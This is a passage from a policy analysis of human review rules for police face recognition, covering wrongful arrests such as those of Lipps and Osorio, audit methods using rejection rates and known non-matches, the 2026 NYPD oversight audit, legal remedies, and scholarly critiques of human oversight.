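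Zibolski defended the case in March 2026 by listing the people who had reviewed it. The State's Attorney had examined the investigation and brought charges, and a judge had found probable cause, issued a warrant and authorised extradition. "This is the criminal justice system at work," he said, as quoted by Coen (2026) in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*. But the prosecutor and the judge could assess only what the police had sent them. If nobody had checked where Lipps was during the frauds, further review of the same file would not reveal her whereabouts.

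The police timeline shows how little it took to undo the case:

- 14 July 2025: police arrest Lipps in Tennessee.
- 30 October: she arrives at the jail in Fargo.
- 12 December: her lawyer tells the prosecutor about evidence that could clear her.
- 19 December: a detective and the prosecutor interview her.
- 23 December: she leaves jail, after the police and the prosecutor decide that it is no longer clear she was involved.

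Lipps had been in custody for five months before that interview, and she was free four days later. Reason reports that her bank records showed purchases in Tennessee. The police say they did not know until 5 December that she was in custody. Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* reports on an email showing that six Fargo detectives had been told of the arrest in July.

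Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million in September 2026. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski admitted in March to "investigative errors" and said police should not have used the face recognition tool, according to the same report.

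As in Dillon's case, one force supplied the match and another sought the warrant. Under the Fargo Police Department's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, officers are to document their requests to approved intelligence centres. A rule worded like this may not cover a match that a neighbouring force passes on. Drafters should apply the duty to find independent evidence to any match that officers use, no matter who ran the search.

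### Looking for evidence against the match

An independent-evidence rule requires police to find evidence of guilt, but in Jacksonville and Fargo the evidence that mattered was of innocence. Dillon, Richardson and Lipps all lived hundreds of miles from the crime. Distance alone does not rule anyone out, because people travel, but it should have prompted police to find out where each of them was at the time.

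A force could require the investigator to answer a few questions in writing before requesting a warrant:

- Where does the person live and work, and is there any sign that they were near the crime?
- Do their height, scars, tattoos and current appearance fit the footage?
- What did witnesses say about the culprit that does not fit this person?
- What searches came back negative?

The prosecutor and the judge should receive the answers along with the match. O'Connell's number-plate search could then have helped the judge assess the case against Dillon.

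Some of these checks can be risky or difficult. Asking suspects about an alibi warns them that police are interested, and a guilty person might flee or destroy evidence. Phone location records usually require their own warrant, and a match may not be enough to get one. In an emergency, such as a kidnapping, police may have to act before they can check anything. But most of the checks that would have helped in Dillon's case were much easier. The police waited more than seven months after the match before requesting a warrant for him, so they had time to compare his scar with the footage.

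The harder objection is that some crimes leave no evidence beyond the match itself. If a stranger commits a robbery and police have only a blurry video and one witness, Detroit's rules may prevent them from arresting the right person. That is a real loss, but the police have no good way to tell the robber from a look-alike. They can keep the match as a lead and wait for a fingerprint, a recovered phone or a second offence.

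### Other settlements

Detroit's agreement with Williams seems to be the only settlement so far that has changed how police use matches. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019 after a false match and a lineup, received $110,000 in August 2024 (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, agreed to pay Randal Reid $200,000 (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*). Reid had spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia on a Louisiana warrant, although he had never been to Louisiana. Neither Oliver's nor Reid's settlement appears to have included new rules on face recognition, though Williams's agreement now covers the Detroit police.

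Payments of this size may not change much by themselves. A city can treat them as an occasional expense, and detectives don't learn from them what to do differently. Dillon is suing for changes in policy as well as money, so Jacksonville could become the second place where a wrongful arrest leads to binding rules. To prevent a repeat of his case, the rules would have to cover both the office that runs the search and the force that requests the warrant.

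## Recording, auditing and enforcing the review

Inspectors, judges and defence lawyers usually investigate whether anyone really checked a match months or years after the review, when the main evidence is what the system stored at the time. A record with only two names and the word "confirmed" doesn't show whether the reviewers compared the data carefully or just clicked to approve the match. A rule requiring review should therefore also specify what the record must contain.

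### What the record needs to contain

An invented log of one live alert shows how much the details matter:

- 14:02:00: the camera image appears on both reviewers' screens.
- 14:02:08: the watchlist photograph appears beside it.
- 14:02:31: the first reviewer answers "same person" and types "same gap in left eyebrow, ears hidden".
- 14:02:32: the second reviewer's screen displays that answer.
- 14:02:33: the second reviewer answers "same person" and gives no reason.

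A log that met only the minimum requirements of the EU AI Act could replace the last three lines with two names. With the full log, an auditor can see that the second reviewer answered one second after a colleague's answer appeared. This does not prove copying, because both photographs had already been on the second reviewer's screen for 24 seconds. But if the same pattern appeared in hundreds of alerts, the auditor could reasonably conclude that only one person was reviewing each alert.

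| What to record | What an auditor can learn from it | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's personal login, role and test results | Whether two different, competent people took part | Colleagues who share a login |
| The exact images on the screen, with any edits | Whether the faces were clear enough to compare | A newer photograph that has replaced the one the reviewer saw |
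| When each image, score and colleague's answer appeared | Whether the reviewer could have copied an answer | Conversation across the desk |
| Time between the images appearing and the answer | Whether there was time to compare the faces | A screen left open during a phone call |
| The answer before and after seeing the software's | How often the software changed the reviewer's mind | A first answer given carelessly because it can be changed |
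| The reason, naming visible features | Whether the reviewer looked at these particular faces | Stock phrases pasted into every case |
| What happened next, and who the person turned out to be | Whether the answer was right | People who walk away before anyone identifies them |

An auditor needs both the original image and the edited one, because an analyst who brightens a dark face or fills in a missing chin may help create the resemblance that the reviewer confirms. In 2022 New York's inspector general for the police could not audit the department's face recognition searches, partly because staff had altered the submitted images before searching and partly because requests arrived in different ways, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*.

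Reviewers should also write down differences, even when they confirm a match. Minnesota Lawyer (2023) describes the case of Kylese Perryman, whom police held for five days although he had tattoos on his right forearm and the suspect had none. If reviewers have to fill in a box for differences, the record will show whether they noted the tattoos or missed them.

The system should save each of the reviewer's answers before anyone acts on the match, and store corrections as new entries instead of overwriting old ones. Otherwise an officer could add a reason after learning that an arrest was a mistake.

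The AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams took almost five years to become public, so a force that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before then. But a complete record also contains photographs of innocent people whom the software picked out in the street, and keeping those for years intrudes on their privacy. One reasonable compromise is to keep the record of any match that led to a stop or arrest for as long as the case file, and to delete the images from rejected alerts once an auditor has had time to sample them.

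### Reading a rejection rate

The simplest number an auditor can take from these records is the share of alerts that reviewers reject. A low rate may mean that the software makes few mistakes or that nobody is looking. Take two invented control rooms, each of which rejects 21 of 1,000 alerts, and assume for simplicity that neither rejects any true matches:

| | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
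| False matches among the 1,000 alerts | 30 | 300 |
| False matches rejected | 21 | 21 |
| False matches confirmed | 9 | 279 |
| Expected rejections of 60 known non-matches | 42 | about 4 |

Two review rooms can reject the same share of alerts even though one catches 70% of false matches and the other only 7%. An auditor can tell them apart by mixing known non-matches into the ordinary alerts, and even ten would usually be enough for a gap this wide. To distinguish reliably between a reviewer who catches 70% and one who catches 60%, the auditor would need roughly 350 known non-matches for each reviewer.

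A high rejection rate is not proof of careful review either, because reviewers also reject true matches. Let *w* be the share of alerts that are wrong, *s* the share of false matches that reviewers reject, and *t* the share of true matches that they reject. The overall rejection rate *R* is then:

*R* = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *t*

An auditor who knows only *R* has one equation with three unknowns. Known non-matches give an estimate of *s*, and volunteers on the watchlist who walk past the camera give an estimate of *t*. The auditor can then work out the remaining unknown:

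*w* = (*R* − *t*) ÷ (*s* − *t*)

Suppose that a control room rejects 30% of its alerts, and that tests show it rejects 70% of false matches and 20% of true ones. The share of alerts that are false is then *w* = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = 20%. Of every 100 alerts, 20 are false and reviewers reject 14 of them, while 80 are true and reviewers reject 16. More than half of the rejections are therefore mistakes, so a high rejection rate does not show that reviewers are accurate. The calculation works only if the test pairs are about as difficult as real alerts. It becomes unstable when reviewers can barely tell true matches from false ones, because the two rejection rates measured in the tests are then close together.

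Under a two-person rule, the auditor can also count disagreements. The invented reviewers from earlier, who each confirm 80% of true matches and 30% of false ones, would disagree about 16% of true matches and 21% of false ones even if their answers had a correlation of 0.5. Skilled reviewers with clear photographs would disagree less often. But a pair that never disagrees over several hundred alerts with blurry photographs is very probably not working separately.

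### The 2026 audit of New York's police

New York City has one of the few outside audits of whether police carried out a required review. On 17 November 2026, the inspector general for the New York Police Department (NYPD), part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on the NYPD's use of face recognition. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says the inspector general found that the NYPD had largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

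The NYPD's rule resembles Detroit's. Before detectives receive a match, a colleague of the analyst has to check it and a supervisor has to sign it off, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a face recognition vendor's article that draws on press reports of the audit. The NYPD's Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 searches in 2025. The Intelligence Division, a separate unit, ran about a third of its own searches without the required supervisor review.

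A third of the searches had no recorded supervisor approval, which is a lot for a rule that the department wrote itself. The number of false matches that reached detectives is still unknown, because some of these searches may have produced no useful candidate, and supervisors may have reviewed others without recording it. For the other two thirds, a recorded approval does not prove that the supervisor compared the faces. The inspector general would need timestamps or known non-matches to check whether they did.

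The audit is also relevant to searches that other agencies run for the police. CaraComp reports that another NYPD unit made nearly 100 approved requests to US Customs and Border Protection to search outside photo collections. The record of who compared the faces may stay with the agency that ran the search, so the police should require a copy before they use the result.

The inspector general made 17 recommendations, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). An NYPD spokesperson told The Chief that the department was reviewing the report. The NYPD rejected 14 of 15 earlier recommendations connected with the surveillance disclosure law, including two on how it used and audited face recognition, the Daily Dot reported. Its overall rejection rate is lower. In April 2026, the New York City Department of Investigation counted 47 rejections, about 17% of all the recommendations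 it was tracking. The inspector general can publish findings but cannot order the police to act on them.

#### Accuracy figures that nobody collected

Earlier reports show that the department has long lacked the figures an auditor would need. CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, a blog post about records that campaigners obtained, says that the NYPD stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 after finding the error rates too high, but kept using the technology. State auditors later found that the department had set no standard for acceptable accuracy, according to *State Audit Recommends Stronger Oversight of NYC’s Artificial Intelligence Programs*. The state comptroller checked again in August 2026 and found that the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations on AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

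As written, the NYPD's current policy is stricter than many statutes. The NYPD (2026) describes face recognition as a process that combines software with human analysis, and states that this process does not by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. An officer who follows the policy therefore cannot count an analyst's agreement with the software as the additional evidence needed to act. Some sole-basis rules do not rule this out.

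The policy is supposed to prevent arrests like that of Trevis Williams. Police arrested him in April 2025 over a public lewdness case in Manhattan after using face recognition. The man they were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody, and prosecutors continued the case for a time after his lawyers said they had evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The Legal Aid Society, which represented him, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years. This count cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only people whom one organisation represented.

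Lawyers can prompt an audit as well as use one. In an August 2025 letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, the Legal Aid Society asked the inspector general to investigate. The letter describes Williams's case, and the inspector general included it in the November 2026 report.

#### Audits elsewhere

Comparable audits are rare, and they mostly check whether agencies followed a procedure. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 face recognition searches while they had no training requirement in place. In Detroit and Western Australia, the police conduct the reviews themselves. No police force seems to have published the share of known non-matches that its reviewers reject, although this would be the most informative measure of whether their review works.

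### The Kentucky ruling on an unchecked match

An audit can expose a missing review, but a person jailed because of one has to go to court for a remedy. In 2024, police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio after somebody tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank. Osorio says that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified him as the culprit solely through face recognition. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) summarises the case.

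CaraComp's article on the ruling adds that Osorio lived in Nebraska and that his photographs clearly differed from the bank footage in face shape and features. If so, a careful reviewer had a fair chance of catching the mistake, which they might not have with a closer look-alike.

The police department already had a sole-basis rule. According to Osorio's complaint, its policy treats a match only as an investigative lead, not as proof of a suspect's identity. CaraComp says the court found that Kilmer had broken this policy, but that probably overstates the ruling. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early normally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Breaking a department's policy does not automatically violate the Constitution, but it does make it harder for a detective to argue that nobody could have known a match needed checking.

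#### Why the detective has no immunity yet

Qualified immunity protects American officials from damages suits unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. A detective in his position can point out that courts have decided very few face recognition cases, so the law is hardly settled.

Meredith rejected the defence at this stage. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". On this view, the right at issue is the long-standing right not to be arrested without probable cause, which applies even when a detective uses a new tool.

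A warrant would normally have helped Kilmer, because an officer can usually rely on a judge's finding of probable cause. This protection weakens if the officer misled the judge by leaving out important facts. Courts then ask whether the application would still have justified a warrant with those facts included. Meredith saw "good reason" to think this application would have failed if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. A detective who wants to avoid such a suit should tell the judge that the name came from face recognition, who compared the faces, and what other evidence there is.

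#### What the ruling leaves open

Osorio still has to prove what Kilmer did, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once the evidence has been gathered. Defendants can also usually appeal a denial of immunity before trial. One district judge's decision does not bind other courts, although lawyers elsewhere will cite it.

The ruling also does not say how much corroboration is enough, or whether it must be independent of the match. The word "uncorroborated" could encourage empty reviews. If Kilmer had asked a colleague to glance at the photographs and agree, he could have argued that the conclusion no longer rested on the software alone. A judge who cared about the purpose of the rule would want to know how the colleague reached that answer, so a record with times and reasons would matter to both sides.

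Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit shows how much this uncertainty matters. Her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant failed in 2025, Insurance Journal reported. Federal courts in Michigan and Kentucky answer to the same appeals court, but the two decisions do not directly conflict because the cases differ. The Detroit officer had both a match and a victim who picked Woodruff from a lineup, whereas Osorio says there was only a match. The Detroit judge was assessing evidence, while Meredith had to take Osorio's allegations as true. A detective with a match and a tainted lineup may therefore still have immunity.

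### Other ways to enforce a review

| Remedy | Who can start it | What it can achieve | Use over a missing or empty review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages suit | The wrongly identified person | Money, sometimes new procedures | Several suits over poorly checked matches |
| Exclusion of evidence | A criminal defendant | Keeps evidence out of the trial | The closest case concerned a warrant based on a match |
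| Disclosure to the defence | A criminal defendant | Reveals how police handled the match | Can expose a missing review but does not punish it |
| Action by a regulator | The regulator, often after a complaint | Fines or a ban on using the system | At least one case, against a US pharmacy chain |
| AI Act fine | A national authority | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Impossible before December 2027 |

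#### Suing the agency or using state law

In the United States, a city or county is liable for an employee's constitutional violation only if the plaintiff shows that the agency's own policy or custom caused the harm. This is why, in the lawsuit of the Florida fisherman Robert Dillon, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) describes Jacksonville's sheriff as the final policymaker for the "quality control" of face recognition results, including those his office passes to other forces. If the court accepts this, Dillon can argue that the lack of a second check was the agency's choice rather than one sergeant's lapse. He has also sued the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs the search system and makes it available to police across Florida and to federal agencies. That claim could test whether the operator of a shared database must ensure that its users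 check their matches.

Perryman tried a similar approach in Minnesota. He sued the city of Bloomington, Hennepin County and a detective for more than $250,000, alleging false arrest under federal and state law and a failure to train. He also asked the court to stop the city and county from using face recognition to identify suspects. The judge dismissed part of the case in 2023. In principle, a failure-to-train claim is well suited to cases where the human review was only a formality, but courts generally require proof that the agency was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk, not just that its training was poor.

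State law can also let people sue companies. Illinois's biometric privacy statute allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proof of further harm. But it regulates consent, storage and disclosure, and does not require anyone to check a match. It also exempts government agencies. A shopper might therefore win damages under it because a shop scanned their face without consent, but not because a guard confirmed a false match.

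#### Evidence and disclosure in criminal cases

A defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully. In a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, police used a match from Clearview AI, a company that searches photographs collected from the web, to justify a search warrant. A county judge ruled the resulting evidence inadmissible, according to Gizmode's *Facial recognition backfires on police in Ohio murder case*. Prosecutors can appeal such rulings, so a lawyer should check whether this one still stands before relying on it. A committee in New Jersey's legislature has advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

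Excluding evidence rarely helps an innocent person, because police who search the wrong home usually find nothing to exclude. Courts may also admit the evidence if police broke only a state's review rule, because the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that an arrest with probable cause can satisfy the Constitution even if it violates state law. A legislature that wants judges to exclude evidence when the required review was not done should therefore say so in the statute.

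Disclosure helps earlier in the case. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the face recognition search that had led police to him. Defence lawyers should ask for the full review record, including rejected candidates and any reviewer who answered "different". An analyst's rejection of the match could help clear the defendant, and American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose such evidence when it is important. The duty is of little use if the software deletes a rejection when a manager asks for another opinion. Many defendants plead guilty before anyone asks for the record.

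#### Regulators

Regulators can act without waiting for a wrongful arrest. European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI tens of millions of euros in total for how it collected and used photographs, not for how its customers reviewed matches. The nearest example of a penalty for poor review is a US case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, accused Rite Aid of using face recognition without reasonable safeguards. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the company had used poor images, had not adequately trained the employees who acted on alerts, and had not monitored how often the alerts were wrong. Employees had followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.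 The FTC did not need a specific rule on review because it treated the practice as unfair to consumers, but it has no such power over police forces.

In the EU, a company that has a person approve significant automated decisions only as a formality can already be fined under the General Data Protection Regulation. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which exceeds the AI Act's maximum for breaching the review duties. But it can be hard to show that a decision was significant enough. Refusing someone a loan clearly qualifies, but asking a customer to leave a shop may not.

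Providers and deployers who break the AI Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The Act lists Article 26 among the deployer's duties that can lead to a fine, but not Article 14(5). To fine a shop, an authority would therefore have to show that it ignored its instructions for use or assigned unsuitable people. A provider that never designed a two-person check would be easier to fine. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, including the police.

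Anyone who thinks a deployer has broken the AI Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority. But a person stopped by a guard because of an alert will rarely know whether one employee or two confirmed it.

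## Deciding whether a human review rule is enough of a safeguard

Even a well-drafted and well-enforced review rule could do harm if it leads a government to accept software it would otherwise have rejected. This is the most serious criticism of such rules, but it rests mostly on research into other kinds of software.

### Green's argument against human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and sorted them by what they ask of people:

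- 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation does.
- 14 emphasise human discretion, for instance by telling judges that they need not follow a risk score.
- 7 require "meaningful" human input. Washington State's face recognition law is one of these.

Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. Restrictions on solely automated decisions change little, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public-sector uses, and token human involvement is enough to comply. Letting people override the software rarely helps, because they are bad at telling when it is wrong. American judges, for example, often overrode release recommendations based on risk scores, so more defendants stayed in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with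 the same score.

"Meaningful" input usually means that the person can disagree with the software, understands how it works and considers other information. Green doubts that these conditions improve decisions. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

A human review rule that doesn't work still reassures people. Officials and the public come to believe that flawed software is safe, and when it causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who should have caught the error. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the people who used it. The police chief at the time said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a "horrible investigation". Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible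 than the detective, because they had chosen to use the technology.

The evidence is narrower than one might expect from 41 documents. Ten concern risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, and these ten make up most of the group on discretion. Only two of Green's main examples, from London and Detroit, involve matching faces.

### From risk scores to faces

A reviewer can evaluate a face match simply by comparing the two photographs, even though Green argues that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. A match is a claim about a present fact, whereas a criminal risk score predicts something like whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. A judge cannot check that prediction when deciding, and must also weigh considerations that the score leaves out.

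The first step applies here only if reviewers confirm a large share of false matches even with both images in front of them. The laboratory results support a weaker claim, that reviewers are unreliable but still reject most false matches. People often wrongly accept 20 to 30% of pairs that show different people, and a suggestion from the software can raise that share.

Evidence from London suggests that human review prevents some mistaken stops but still allows many. Green cites research by Fussey and Murray, who found that police judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Of the 42 matches they counted across six deployments, officers rejected 16 and accepted 26, but only 8 turned out to be correct. Officers lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14, nearly two thirds, were the wrong person. Without any review, officers would have had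 16 more people to stop, most of them probably wrongly matched.

The second step also needs its own evidence, because a useless review does no extra harm if it persuades nobody. *Bridges* supports Green here, since South Wales Police relied on its human "failsafe" to answer the complaint that it had never established whether the software was biased. Other cases fit less well, because some governments evidently want the technology enough to adopt it without the reassurance of a human review. Detroit's police began using face recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input or council approval, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). Sweden's parliament legalised live use in a law that does not mention a reviewer.

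Green also objects that even perfect review would leave the surveillance in place and make it harder to oppose. This is an argument against face recognition itself, so no number of reviewers will satisfy somebody who considers the technology unjust. People who accept its use in murder investigations have no reason to abandon review because of this objection.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

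*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how blame can fall on people who had little control over a system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators were acting on misleading readings.

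Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became public.

The person who reviews matches is much easier to blame for a mistake than the system's technicians. A wrongful arrest is sudden and sometimes very public, and the reviewer had both faces on the screen, so anyone can say the reviewer should have noticed the difference. But someone else normally chose the match threshold, camera, watchlist size and number of alerts per shift.

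Some blame is still fair, because a reviewer who confirms a match without looking has more control than an operator with a faulty gauge. The Detroit detective could also have checked where Williams was during the theft. The police chief was therefore right to criticise the investigation, although he did not mention his own part in it.

Sharing a decision among several people can also leave no one responsible for it. Detroit's three sign-offs did not prevent Porcha Woodruff's arrest, and her lawsuit against the investigating officer failed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to how a system involves people, because many failures are outside those people's control. A police force could apply this by having a named manager sign for the threshold and staffing, just as reviewers sign for each match.

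### What the reviewer is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticize lawmakers for often adding a person to an automated process without saying what that person should achieve. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it assume that adding a human to a machine combines the strengths of both, and overlook the new errors that arise when the two interact. The paper takes no general position for or against human involvement.

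They list nine roles that a human might have. Applied to a rule that requires people to check face matches, these give mixed results:

| Role | What it would require | Does reviewing matches provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors or bias | Skill, time and clear images; for bias, results for whole groups | Some errors; bias is invisible in a single pair |
| Take over when the system fails | Power to stop using the system | Only if reviewers can suspend it, not just reject a match |
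| Give reasons | An explanation that the affected person can see | Not if the record contains only "confirmed" |
| Respect dignity | Treating the person as more than data | Barely; the person cannot speak before the review |
| Bear responsibility | Real control over the result | Partly; managers control the working conditions |
| Show that something has been done | A human presence | Yes, even if the review is useless |
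| Slow the process | Time spent on each case | It delays stops but not scanning |
| Preserve a job | A human presence | Yes, but this does not protect the person matched |
| Link the system to its users | Clear communication | Sometimes, when an operator briefs officers |

A useless review shows that something has been done just as well as a careful one does. A statute should therefore specify the result it requires, such as rejecting false matches before police stop anyone. An auditor could then measure how often reviewers achieve this, and a police force could not defend a poor result by saying that a human was involved.

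Human review slows live surveillance too little to be a useful limit on it, because reviewers handle only the alerts. In the earlier example, the camera scans 100,000 people and produces 19 alerts. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every alert, review takes 19 minutes of staff time a day, and the camera still scans everyone. Review limits retrospective searches more if each candidate needs half a day of forensic comparison, because a force can then run far fewer searches.

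Even when reviewers have a clear role, human review can fail if they are punished for performing it. Crootof and colleagues describe software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company insists that doctors make the final decision, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A control-room operator is in a similar position if managers investigate every rejected alert that later proves correct but never investigate the false matches that the operator confirmed.

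One criticism of the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act was that it left nobody responsible for the human and the software as a combined system. The draft required users of the software to follow the provider's instructions but gave them no separate duty to train the person overseeing it. Article 26(2) of the final Act partly fixed this, although responsibility is still divided.

### The case for keeping the reviewer

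Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without a human review rule. Its MiDAS software accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. A 44% error rate is also awful, but if the state was going to use MiDAS anyway, removing the reviewers would probably have made things worse.

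Detroit's former police chief admitted that the city's face recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green cites this as a reason to ban it. As long as the police use such a system, that error rate is also a strong reason to keep checking its results.

Green does not propose letting the software act alone, and accepts that better design might improve oversight. One method Green considers promising is to have people record their own answer before seeing the software's, but in a later experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who did this still gave up correct answers. But a police force can test its reviewers on known non-matches, and Green's criticism of untested assurances does not apply to a review that performs well on such a test.

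Human oversight may also work better for face matching than for newer software. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that oversight is workable when software performs a narrow task and a person judges whether the result makes sense in a wider context. The argument does not hold for general-purpose AI that automates the analysis itself. A face search is a narrow task, but a reviewer who sees only two photographs has no wider context. A detective who can check an alibi has that context, so the argument supports rules requiring independent evidence even more than it supports review rules.

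#### How much extra use would cancel the benefit

The dispute over false legitimacy depends partly on what would happen without a review rule. Suppose that police would use the technology anyway, and that reviewers confirm a share *s* of false matches. If the promise of review multiplies the number of searches by *g*, the number of false matches that police act on changes by a factor of:

*g* × *s*

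Review reduces the number of mistakes as long as *s*, the share of false matches that reviewers confirm, multiplied by the factor by which use grows is below 1. With *s* = 0.3, use would have to more than triple before the rule led to more mistakes. The careless control room in the earlier audit example confirmed 93% of false matches, so an 8% increase in use would cancel the benefit of its review. Green's criticism is therefore much stronger against an untested review than against one that catches most errors.

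If the alternative to a review rule is a ban, every wrongful stop that follows a match is one that would not have happened otherwise. This was essentially the choice in Washington State, where the ACLU wanted a moratorium. The formula also counts only mistakes, so it leaves out the loss of privacy for everyone the cameras scan.

### Whether a reviewer makes people more accepting

Some research suggests that the promise of human involvement increases trust. In Aoki's 2021 online experiment on nursing care plans, people initially trusted an AI system more if they learned that humans were still involved in the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman, who found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate as AI played a larger part in it. However, the source of the data mattered far more than who or what made the decision.

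Neither result is about checking face matches, where a reviewer may matter less than other factors. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2019 survey in which acceptance of face recognition ranged from 38% in Germany to 67% in China, with the United States at 50% and the United Kingdom at 48%. People who thought the technology improved security were particularly likely to accept it. The survey measured general acceptance, so it cannot show how much a promise of human review would increase acceptance.

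The EU AI Act also aims to build trust. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that oversight is supposed to reduce risks and so encourage people and organisations to adopt AI. That is fine if the oversight works, but if it doesn't, the public will trust the system too much, which is what Green fears.

Researchers have recently done more to explain how software influences human reviewers than to measure that influence. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that software can change what people notice and how confident they feel, even when they remain responsible for the final decision. It also criticises research on oversight for focusing on the operator instead of the people affected.

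*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch tool that helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for benefits. The official register emphasises that a caseworker has the final say. The paper describes a hypothetical but plausible failure of this safeguard, in which the tool uses outdated information, the caseworker assumes that it is simply applying the law, and somebody loses benefits they are entitled to. The register shows that officials use human involvement to reassure the public, but it does not show whether the public believes them.

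A survey experiment could test the claim directly. Researchers could describe the same police camera system to three groups. The first group would hear nothing about review, the second would hear that two officers check every match, and the third would hear this and also that the officers confirm 2 of every 10 false matches. If support were higher in the second group than in the other two, the promise of review would be creating more trust than the officers' performance justified. Nobody appears to have published such a test for face matching.

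### Building distrust of reviewers into the system

Laux, who also co-wrote the criticism of the AI Act's duty on automation bias, has proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections, courts and the separation of powers guard against officials who fail or abuse their power, and these precautions give citizens a reason to trust the system.

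Laux proposes six principles for human oversight: overseers must justify how they work, auditors should rotate, groups should take some decisions, no institution should hold too much power, people should be able to challenge decisions, and the process should be transparent. For face matching, a police force could publish its reviewers' results on known non-matches and separate the reviewers from the investigators, as Utah normally does. A drawback of rotation is that an auditor who has just learned to assess one system must hand it over to somebody with less experience.

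Laux suggests that the second of the EU's two reviewers may guard against bad incentives, but that a group of two is too small to gain much accuracy from combining judgments. He recommends adding a third if the aim is greater competence. Whether a third reviewer helps depends on how the group decides.

Take reviewers who each confirm 80% of true matches and 30% of false ones, and assume that their errors are independent. If two of three must agree, the chance of confirming a match is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is one reviewer's chance of confirming it:

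| Who must confirm | False matches confirmed, of 10 | True matches confirmed, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.0 | 7.2 |
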